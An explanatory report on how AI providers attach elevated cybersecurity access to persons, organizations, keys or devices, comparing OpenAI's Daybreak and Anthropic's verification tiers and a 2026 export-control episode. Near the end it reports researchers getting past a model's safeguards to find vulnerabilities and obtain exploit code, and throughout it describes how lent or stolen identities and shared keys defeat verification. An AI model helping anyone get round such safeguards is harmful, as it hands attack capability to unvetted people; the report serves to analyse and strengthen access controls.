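# What entity should carry trust when access to AI capabilities depends on verified identity

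## What does it mean for a person, organization, key or device to carry trust?

Some AI companies give vetted customers capabilities that they refuse to everyone else. Cybersecurity is the clearest case, because finding a hole in a network helps both the people defending it and the people breaking in. OpenAI's Daybreak program offers approved customers specialized security models, and settings of its ordinary models that refuse fewer security requests. Anthropic has begun asking some users for identity documents "when accessing certain capabilities", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Elevated access is permission to use a model, or a less restricted setting of it, that ordinary customers do not get.

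A company that offers elevated access to an AI model wants to give it to some people, such as a hospital's security team, and keep it from others, such as a ransomware gang. But its servers receive requests with credentials attached, meaning a secret or some other proof that the caller is entitled to access. AWS's *How IAM works*, which documents how Amazon's cloud service controls permissions, lists the contents of a request: the action, the resource it concerns, the identity under which the caller signed in, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. That identity is a name in the system and doesn't establish which human sent the request. The provider therefore has to attach its permission to something it can recognize from a request, which could be a person, an account, an organization, an API key (the secret string that a program sends to identify itself) or a device.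 Whichever one the provider picks is the entity that carries trust, and anyone who gains control of that entity also gains the permission.

### From identity check to single request

Between a stranger's application and a working request lie several separate steps, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

The chain usually starts with identity proofing, a one-time check that a real person or organization is who it claims to be. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes mainly for federal agencies, divide the proofing of a person into three steps. First, the provider collects documents and details and uses them to identify a single individual. Second, it confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate. Third, it confirms that the documents belong to the applicant. A stolen passport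 can pass the first two steps but should fail the third. A live selfie helps with that step, and both OpenAI and Anthropic may ask for one.

Banks call the check on a customer "know your customer", or KYC. In AI access programs, the term mostly refers to checks on individuals. The equivalent for organizations is "know your business", or KYB. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* asks for a legal name that matches official records, an address and, in some cases, a tax or registration number and evidence that the person filling in the form may act for the company. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number, plus a government photo ID from the person who completes the verification. A check on an organization can therefore include a check on a person, but it covers only one person on one occasion, and that person may never use the model.

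Verifying an applicant's identity does not settle whether the applicant should have elevated access. NIST's identity proofing guidelines exclude decisions about suitability. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a KYB check, if OpenAI requests one, followed by an internal review of eligibility and suitability. OpenAI considers, among other things, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A company that passes the KYB check can still be refused, and a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval.

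If the answer is yes, the provider records a grant approving a particular organization or person for a particular tier of elevated access. Grants are narrow. At OpenAI, approval for the lower Daybreak tier does not include the higher one, and one of the models in the higher tier needs its own approval. A grant also may not take effect immediately. The Daybreak controls are off by default, and an owner on the customer's side has to turn them on for particular users or for a particular API project, which is a subdivision of an OpenAI organization with its own keys and settings. The customer therefore makes part of the trust decision. OpenAI vets the organization and sets the limits, and the owner decides which people and programs get access within them.

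Those people and programs need credentials, and authentication checks, at each login or request, that the caller holds the credential issued to the proofed party. According to NIST's *Glossary*, the caller demonstrates "possession and control" of something bound to an account. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025), the overview volume of the same NIST set, sorts the proofs into something you know (a password), something you have (a device containing a cryptographic key) and something you are (a fingerprint). Multi-factor authentication requires more than one of these kinds, so a password plus a PIN does not qualify, since both are things you know.

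Many companies add single sign-on, which OpenAI describes as letting people sign in with the account they already use for work or school. The employer's login system authenticates the employee and passes the result to the AI provider, so the provider relies on how well the employer runs that system.

After a user logs in, the server opens a session, during which the user's software sends a session secret instead of logging in again. If a colleague sits down at the unlocked laptop, the server still attributes the colleague's requests to the first user. NIST uses the term "reauthentication" for checking during a session that the same person is still there. Programs that use an API key generally send the key with every request instead of opening a session.

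The last step is authorization, which decides whether this caller may do this particular thing. AWS denies requests by default and allows one only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. With at least one OpenAI model, an API request from a fully approved project still gets the standard safeguards unless the request itself names the Daybreak tier.

The five candidates enter this chain at different points. A person takes part in proofing and again in login. An organization takes part in proofing and is usually what the grant names. The account begins as a record at enrollment, and later steps refer back to it. An API key exists only once someone with the right permissions creates it, and a device matters at login if the provider requires one. Of the five, only the key is included in a program's request. The server uses it to look up the project the key belongs to, the organization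 that project belongs to, and the grant that organization has. Any one of these links can be wrong even when the others are right.

### Two different checks, and neither shows intent

Proofing and authentication fail independently. A thief who steals a carefully proofed researcher's password gets all the access that proofing gave the researcher. A fraudster who passes proofing with someone else's documents can protect the account with the best login hardware, but the hardware will only keep out the documents' real owner.

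OpenAI's rules for individual applicants treat verifying a person's identity and securing their account as separate steps. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the identity check connects a real person to a ChatGPT account, and the passkey (a login credential, here stored in a physical device) protects that account at later logins. OpenAI can suspend a person's access because their login setup no longer meets its rules, even if their identity remains verified. It also requires individuals to finish the account-security steps before they can start identity verification.

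Neither check reveals what the user means to do. Suppose a security analyst with a valid passport and a hardware passkey uses the model to test a system without permission. Her login looks exactly as it did the day before, when she was working on her employer's own servers. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the identification and use-case questions are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI relies on them in combination with its other safeguards. Identity does provide someone to hold responsible afterwards. It probably also makes it harder for a banned user to return, because OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organization.

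### The five candidates

A person here means a natural person. According to NIST's *Introduction* to the guidelines, one person can have several digital identities, so a provider that approves a person must also decide which of that person's logins the approval covers.

An account is a record kept by the provider. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, the record holds information about one enrolled individual and the credentials bound to that individual. In practice, accounts are less strictly tied to individuals. NIST's separate catalogue of security controls, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* reproduces, lists shared, group and service accounts among the ordinary types, and AWS's *IAM Identities* describes the record behind a login as representing "a human user or programmatic workload". An account may therefore stand for one person, several people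 who share a password, or a program that runs unattended, and the provider cannot tell which from the account's name.

For access purposes, an organization is also a record, the customer entry that a provider approves. The company is the legal body that signs contracts and can go to court, and it may hold several organizations. At OpenAI, a firm's ChatGPT workspace and its API organization have separate memberships and permissions, and access to one does not include access to the other. One successful Daybreak application covers both, but an owner still has to configure each.

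An API key is a string of characters that a program attaches to its requests. An ordinary key is a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for a closely related kind of token, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without further proof.

A device, such as a laptop, phone or USB security key, can carry trust when it contains a secret that cannot leave it. A login that uses the secret then shows that the device was present.

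NIST's guidelines cover in detail people, their accounts and the things they log in with. They define identity proofing only for natural persons, and NIST says they do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to APIs on someone's behalf. A security team's software calls a model in these ways, so evidence about organizations and keys has to come from other sources.

### Five tests for comparing them

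Suppose a security company has 40 employees, two outside contractors and an automated scanner that calls a model through the API. The provider keeps separate records for the company's chat organization and its API organization. The company has applied for elevated access, and the provider must decide exactly what to approve.

Candidates for carrying trust differ in what somebody has checked about them. If an employee showed a passport and took a selfie, the provider has evidence about that employee. If the provider verified the company, it knows that the registration records match and perhaps that one representative is real, but it may know nothing about the other 39 employees or the two contractors. It knows only that the scanner's key was created by someone with the necessary permissions in the project.

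Keys and devices also differ in whether they can be copied or lent. In the sample request that Jones and Hardt print, the entire proof of permission is one line of text. If a developer at the firm pastes a line like that into a message to a contractor, the contractor gains access and the developer keeps it, so nothing prompts anyone to notice. A hardware security key resists copying. The developer can still lend it, but then has to do without it.

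Who is accountable for misuse is a separate question from who gained access. NIST gives accountability for high-risk actions, such as changing the rate at which a dam releases water, as one reason to verify people's identities. Shared accounts undermine that accountability. The NIST 800-53 Controls Catalogue's *AC-2(9): Account Management* cites their "lack of accountability" as a risk to consider before permitting them. If six analysts at the firm use one login, the provider can hold the firm responsible for misuse, but the firm may be unable to tell which analyst did it.

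The fourth test is what stops working when the provider withdraws its trust. Disabling the scanner's key stops the scanner. Withdrawing the grant from the API organization stops every approved program there, and withdrawing it from the whole company takes the tool away from 40 people over what may have been one contractor's mistake. A provider that can withdraw trust only from the whole company has a reason to hesitate. The loss can be milder for an individual. OpenAI notes that losing Daybreak approval does not delete the person's ChatGPT account or chats.

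Finally, every requirement excludes someone. OpenAI does not approve individuals under 18 for Daybreak, does not offer the program in every region, and rejects two named models of security key. Its identity check does not accept mobile driver's licenses or other digital ID cards, which excludes anyone whose only valid ID is on a phone. The higher Daybreak tier is closed to individual applicants, whatever their credentials. The firm's scanner cannot present a passport or a face, so any rule that requires a person to be present denies it access unless a person or organization vouches for it.

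## How do AI companies' access programs divide the trust now?

OpenAI and Anthropic run the two most developed access programs, both for cybersecurity work. In both programs, individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, and the higher tiers are open only to organizations. OpenAI began by verifying individuals and soon had verified thousands, while Anthropic first limited its strongest model to a group of chosen partners and widened access later.

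### OpenAI: from a pilot to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 because its safeguards were hindering security professionals, whose requests, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", can look just like an attacker's. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the pilot as a framework based on identity and trust. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invite-only program. According to Willison's blog post *14th April 2026* (2026), individuals verified themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the identity company Persona processed.

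By April, OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and had added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

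In May the program had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with sample requests. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused a request for a working exploit of a published vulnerability or offered a safer substitute, such as a tool that checks software versions. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified customer but refused to run it against a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was offering as a preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, would do that. A live system may belong to someone else, so misjudging a customer does more damage at this level.

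OpenAI was also adding login rules that differed by type of applicant. From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on OpenAI's own Advanced Account Security. An organization could instead attest that its single sign-on resisted phishing, meaning a fake login page could not capture anything an attacker could reuse. OpenAI can see the security settings on an individual's account, but it accepted an organization's word about its single sign-on.

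The Hacker News (2026) dates the wider Daybreak initiative to May. The present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, followed on August 10. Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware or responding to an intrusion, and Red adds models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers using an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access.

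Blue therefore makes almost no difference to the most dangerous requests. It removes the filters that run outside the model, but the model still refuses many of these requests because of its training. A fraudster who obtained Blue access to GPT-5.6 Sol would have gained much less than one who obtained Red, which helps explain why OpenAI can offer Blue to people it knows only from an ID check and a security key.

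OpenAI has since narrowed the access individuals can get. In August, it said that approved individuals could have either tier. By late November, it offered Red only to business and enterprise organizations, though a few individuals may hold it as an exception. Blue also covers less of the current range of models than it once did. It still reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But the models OpenAI released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red, so an individual can pass every check and still get only standard access to them.

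GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models fall between these groups. A person with Blue turned on gets reduced refusals from these models if their workspace or API organization has Red approval, and standard safeguards if it does not. Two analysts with the same job and personal setting could get different answers because their employers hold different grants.

To apply today, an individual needs a paid plan, Advanced Account Security, a physical security key and a successful identity check. OpenAI gave existing individual members until October 1 to meet the security rules. Any user in an organization can start an application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. Governments have a separate route, and OpenAI's enterprise form asks whether the applicant is a government entity or working on behalf of one. If OpenAI wants a know-your-business (KYB) check, Persona emails the contact named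 on the form. For Red, an owner of the workspace or API organization contacts an OpenAI account representative. OpenAI says the organization must enforce single sign-on wherever it uses Red.

OpenAI requires separate approval for its most capable cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model, which finds and validates exploitable vulnerabilities, on November 5. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that a small number of approved customers would get it first because of concern about misuse. Red approval makes an organization eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber but not for GPT-6 Cyber. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from a network address on an approved list.

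### Anthropic: from one level of access to three

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level until October 2026. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the mid-2026 rules. Anthropic blocked work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, even for approved customers. It blocked "dual-use" work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, only for customers without approval. Each approval applied to one organization ID, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days. The program covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's strongest cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview, was available through a restricted program called Project Glasswing.

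Anthropic's current page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), divides access into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds authorized attacks, including penetration testing (breaking into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses) and writing exploits. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer systems. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and some other activities. The program adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester faces the same restrictions on biology as before.

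All three of Anthropic's tiers include the same models, among them Mythos, whereas OpenAI's Blue customers cannot use its specialized cyber models. Anthropic's lowest tier therefore includes the strongest model in the program, and Anthropic relies on safeguards to block work reserved for higher tiers. If those safeguards fail, customers in the lowest tier can probably do that work too.

People who work on their own, for example by maintaining open-source software or hunting for bug bounties, can apply for Defense Access but not for higher tiers. Their approval covers only themselves. Organizations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan or its API can apply for any tier. Defense Access has no default limit on users, but Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and up to 25 for Specialized Access. In both tiers, the customer may add only people from the team named in its application.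 In Claude Console, where customers manage API access, every organization administrator counts toward the limit, and a customer that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

The evidence rises with the tier. A Defense applicant goes through identity or business verification, describes the security work and accepts the terms. For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on what kind of organization is applying:

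- An in-house red team, meaning employees who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses, must show that the company has a security program. An ISO 27001 certificate would do, as would a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. The applicant also names the team and its lead, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It then adds staff certifications, public work or a redacted test report.
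- A security testing firm needs one outside credential in its own name. This could be a testing accreditation or credit for a recent entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.
- A smaller testing firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and some redacted proof of recent client work.
- A government red team provides much the same evidence about its people and its tests as a company's own team, without the separate proof of a security program.

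Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For security controls, it instead asks the organization to attest that they are in place. Defense Access customers attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, this tier will also require phishing-resistant login and no longer allow long-lived keys.

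Red Team applicants attest to phishing-resistant login, accounts on the company's own domain, devices the organization controls, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic can enforce part of this itself by keeping a Claude Console workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, which for the higher tiers include turning off API keys. It can't verify background checks from those settings, so it appears to rely on the customer's word for them.

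The US government takes part only in the top tier, Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic doesn't specify what the government examines or whether it can veto an applicant. To qualify, an organization must show that it is authorized to test critical infrastructure and list the work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running such infrastructure is not enough. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand is slowing the Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access.

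Some grounds for refusal apply to an organization at any tier. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) mentions an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organization to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

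### The tiers side by side

| Tier | Who is vetted | Who submits the application | What the grant attaches to | Credential and device rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, individual | The person | The person | The person's ChatGPT account | Advanced Account Security and at least one physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, organization | The organization, with KYB on request | An owner or administrator | ChatGPT workspace and API organization, then chosen roles and projects | API requests need a key from an enabled project; onboarding may add other rules |
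| OpenAI Daybreak Red | The organization, separately from Blue | An owner, through an account representative | As for Blue; GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval | Single sign-on; listed network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber through the API |
| Anthropic Defense Access, individual | The person | The person | The person's own account | Multi-factor login; phishing-resistant login and no long-lived API keys from December 15 |
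| Anthropic Defense Access, organization | The organization and the person applying | An owner or administrator | One organization, then a workspace or role; everyone on a Team plan | Same as for individuals, plus an attestation |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | The organization, the person applying and the testing team's record | An owner or administrator | One organization, then a workspace or role, for up to 75 users | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts, organization-controlled devices, outbound network controls |
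| Anthropic Specialized Access | As for Red Team, with the US government involved in the review | An owner or administrator | One organization, then a workspace or role, for up to 25 users | Red Team rules plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

Both programs admit individuals only to the lowest tier, and the higher tiers add to the requirements organizations must meet. A customer with Specialized Access has passed a business check and made promises about its staff, their logins and their laptops. OpenAI's Red tier adds fewer published rules, but it still requires the organization to be approved and also restricts how people log in and, for GPT-6 Cyber, which networks API requests come from.

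Neither company gives a full explanation for excluding individuals. One likely reason is that a person working alone can't supply much of what the higher tiers require. A freelance researcher can buy the same security key as a bank's employee, but has no employer to run a background check or manage the laptop. Organizations can also discipline or replace an employee who misuses the model. But the rule keeps some independent researchers out of the stronger tiers unless they join an organization, even though they have better public records than the testing firms that qualify.

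OpenAI and Anthropic both give the main grant to the organization, but they draw its boundaries differently. One OpenAI application covers both chat and API access, while Anthropic treats a customer's Claude account and Console account as separate organizations that each need their own application. An Anthropic customer on the Enterprise plan can limit access to selected roles, but on the Team plan every user gets it, including people who do no security work.

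Anthropic and OpenAI still decide who gets access when customers use their models through a cloud provider. Anthropic requires customers who use Claude through Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry or Amazon's cloud to link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and then apply. To link the accounts, someone on the customer's side runs a setup command in the cloud account, which shows that they administer it. In mid-2026, Microsoft customers instead entered their account identifiers in a form, which proved less. OpenAI also has to approve customers who use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock. In April, it had warned that it may be less able to see who is making a request and why when customers come through another company's platform.

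Anthropic and OpenAI both want to see some of what customers do after approval. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organizations. It limits the program on Bedrock because that service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. OpenAI generally requires extra safety processing when a project uses GPT-6 Cyber without ordinary data retention.

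### Verifying many or inviting a few

The case for verifying many people starts from the fact that attackers already use AI. In February, OpenAI argued that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. If that is right, refusing defenders access today only briefly delays attackers, who will soon get similar help elsewhere. In April, OpenAI also wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed objective criteria such as strong identity verification, applied more automatically over time.

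This argument is strongest for organizations that nobody would think to invite. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) points out that many have no security team on duty when a flaw becomes public on a Friday night. In September, OpenAI announced a program for frontline defenders that includes $1 billion in subsidized access, along with training and technical help. Still, the first participants OpenAI named in April were mostly large banks and established security and technology companies, including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Even when small organizations are allowed to apply, they may still lack the staff to do so or to use what they get.

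Anthropic took the opposite approach with Mythos. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), the company had said the technology was too dangerous to release to the general public. Instead, it gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing, and each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The trade publication IDM reported that Anthropic wanted to prioritize critical infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers as the project grew. A small, well-chosen group can do a lot of good, since fixing widely used software also protects people who never use the model.

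The early results partly support that view. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported in June that partners had already found more than 10,000 high or critical security flaws, which is a lot of useful work from a small group. But finding a flaw does not fix it, and we cannot tell from the figure how many more a larger group would have found or how much misuse the restriction prevented.

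Limiting access to a small group also helps when a model is new and its abilities are uncertain. With 200 partners, the developer can examine each one and follow up on odd behavior, which is much harder with thousands. The drawback is that the developer decides who counts as important, and capable defenders outside its network have to wait for access. Anthropic did not present the restriction as permanent. It told IDM's readers that "Cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner" and that it wanted institutions to prepare for them.

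The two approaches have since moved toward each other. In May, Anthropic said that stronger safeguards would let it release models with Mythos-level abilities widely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* then announced an expansion of the verification program, and since October individuals with Defense Access have been able to use a Mythos model. Anthropic is moving the Glasswing partners into Specialized Access, and they don't need new approval for current models. OpenAI, which had argued for wide access, has started GPT-6 Cyber with a small number of customers.

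Both companies now limit their riskiest access to a small group and offer less risky access to a wider group through verification. They still have to decide how long a new capability stays with the small group. The best evidence for that decision would be the rate of misuse among approved customers in each tier, but neither company includes these rates on its program pages.

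## Can trust rest on the individual person?

The simplest reason to attach elevated access to individual people is that a person can go to prison for misusing an AI model. Prosecutors can also charge a company, but its owners may be able to close it and register another. A provider that can recognize individuals can also refuse someone it has banned when they try to open a new account.

A good record could last too. Suppose an analyst uses a restricted model at a bank for three years without incident and then takes a job at a hospital. The bank's access stays with the bank. A provider that trusted her personally, rather than trusting only organizations, could count those three years in her favor when the hospital applies. OpenAI and Anthropic make little use of individual records so far, since both admit individuals only to their lowest tiers.

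Trust can rest on an individual only if the provider knows who the person is and that person is the one using the model. Identity proofing helps with the first requirement but does very little for the second.

### What a document and a selfie establish

In NIST's 2025 guidelines on identity proofing, Temoshok and colleagues sort identity checks, including the document-and-selfie kind that OpenAI and Anthropic use, into three levels of confidence. Level 1 confirms the applicant's basic details with a credible source and takes some steps to link them to the applicant. NIST designed it to limit bulk attacks, such as a program that enrolls thousands of invented people. Level 2 requires more evidence and a stricter match between applicant and document, which should stop basic forgeries and the use of stolen documents. Level 3 adds an on-site session with a trained agent and requires the proofing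 service to collect at least one biometric characteristic, so a check completed at home on a phone can reach Level 2 at most.

NIST requires only a few details to establish an identity. The details a proofing service uses must include a government identifier, such as a passport number, and should normally include the person's name, date of birth and a physical or digital address. Occupation, employer and nationality are not on the list. A provider that has verified an applicant's identity to Level 2 may therefore not know whether she is a penetration tester or a dentist, and has to find out some other way.

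A verified name lets the provider look the person up in other records. OpenAI has used Persona to screen new signups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* tells proofing services to check death records, which helps catch people using a dead person's identity, and recommends looking for warning signs such as a phone number that has just moved to a new device. These checks are mostly aimed at impostors and do little to stop someone who verifies her real identity but plans to give the account to somebody else.

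Repeating the check would narrow that gap but not close it. If a provider asked for a new selfie every week, the verified person could take the selfie and hand the laptop back.

### OpenAI's one-ID rule

OpenAI began asking API organizations for ID in April 2025, saying that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. By October 2026, an individual could verify only one account or organization in total, and could lose access by attempting more.

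Both rules try to make organizations scarce. Creating another customer record costs almost nothing, so someone whose organization has been banned can create a new one. An attacker might also want many organizations at once, to spread suspicious requests so thinly that no single customer stands out. If every organization needs a real person's ID, the attacker needs a supply of people.

Under the 2025 rule, a person who verified one organization on day 0 could verify others on days 90, 180, 270 and 360, for a total of five in 365 days. The current rule allows one. An attacker who wanted to verify 100 fake organizations within a year would have needed 20 IDs under the old rule and now needs 100. If every borrowed identity costs the same, each fake organization is now five times as expensive. The difference grows over longer periods because the old allowance kept renewing. Someone with a passport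 valid for ten years could have used it to verify 41 organizations.

The limit applied to each ID in 2025 and now applies to each individual, a change in wording that may also matter. Read literally, the 2025 limit let someone with a passport and a driver's license use both. To enforce the current limit, OpenAI or Persona has to recognize that two documents belong to the same person.

The rule also burdens honest users. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, an April 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the 90-day limit applied no matter how many organizations a person administered. The current rule seems harder on consultants who set up accounts for several clients. It could also affect the analyst who moved from the bank to the hospital. If she had used her ID to verify the bank's organization, she might be unable to verify the hospital's, and a colleague would have to do it.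 The rule limits how many organizations one person can verify, but it also makes it harder for people to carry their verification to a new job.

An attacker who has used up one identity must borrow, buy or steal another. The harder that is, the more protection the rule gives.

### Lent, sold and stolen identities

The best evidence comes from prosecutions over North Korean IT workers. Sanctions keep these workers out of the US job market, so they take remote jobs at American companies under other people's names, and their pay helps fund North Korea's weapons programs. The employers had usually checked somebody's identity, but a different person did the work.

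Some of the identities' owners had lent them willingly. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three Americans who let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names and helped them get through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Two of the men, Alexander Travis and Jason Salazar, took drug tests on the workers' behalf. The employers then sent laptops to the men's homes, and the men installed software that let the workers operate the laptops from abroad. Travis was an active-duty US Army soldier at the time.

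These employers had asked for more than a passport photo and a selfie, but the checks still failed because the people whose identities they were checking were cooperating with the fraud. Someone who lends his identity to verify an AI account would have less to do, since he could pass with his own passport and selfie.

Other identities came from Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities. He managed as many as 871 of them, and his customers got work at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. In a third case, two men and their accomplices used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, according to the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

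A stolen name and Social Security number would not pass a competent document-and-selfie check, because the thief would also have to forge the physical document and fool the face match. This makes Didenko's 871 identities less useful for this purpose than they look, and people willing to lend their identities more useful.

The three Americans who lent their identities received at least $3,450, $4,500 and $51,397. At the lowest of those prices, 100 identities would cost $345,000, and the 20 that sufficed under OpenAI's old rule would have cost $69,000. But the men did much more than take a selfie, and their scheme ran for about three years. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a proposal for letting people vouch anonymously for the software they use, cites a study by Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for small jobs. The jobs include credential fraud and getting around login checks, at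 a median of $25. At that price, 100 verifications would cost $2,500. Neither price was measured for OpenAI's check, and a criminal group would react very differently to a cost of $2,500 than to one of $345,000. The rule probably stops casual abuse, but I would not expect it to stop a state.

Lending an identity carries a risk that lending a password often doesn't, because the lender's real name is on the record. Travis received a 12-month prison sentence. The court ordered the three men to forfeit a total of about $1.28 million, roughly all that the employers had paid in salaries, although the men had kept only a small part of it. Anyone who knew about those orders would want much more than $3,450 to lend an identity.

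The punishment came late, however, as the men pleaded guilty three years after the scheme ended in November 2022. In the case of the 80 stolen identities, prosecutors had also charged eight other people, who were still at large when the two men were sentenced. A verified identity gives investigators a person to start from, but they may only be able to arrest the person who lent the name.

### When the law asked about nationality

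In June 2026 the US government made access to two AI models depend on a fact about each user that the provider had no way to check. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, and both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

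On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export control order that required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

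Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The order drew on an older idea in US export law. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague at the next desk, the law treats the disclosure as an export because the colleague may take the knowledge home. *§ 734.13 Export*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), calls this a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The employer ordinarily needs a license if sending the same technology to that country would require one.

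A passport doesn't always show which country US export rules assign to a person. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in the United Kingdom. For export purposes, a release to that person counts as a release to the UK, even if it takes place in Germany or the United States. The rule would not apply if the same person had a US green card, and it also exempts refugees and people with asylum. In unclear cases, BIS looks at a person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, which a phone app can't determine from a photograph.

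The June order was simpler in that it covered all destinations, so Anthropic only needed to know whether a user counted as foreign, not which country they belonged to. Even so, if the usual exemptions applied, neither an Indian passport nor a US driver's license would have been enough to decide whether someone could have access.

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department could use the law this way. Its order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has often sent such letters about chip sales to specific customers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security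 had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export when no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The Commerce Department first restored access through organizations. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities "and their foreign national employees", or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could change the list at any time and that Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. The department withdrew the whole order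 on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

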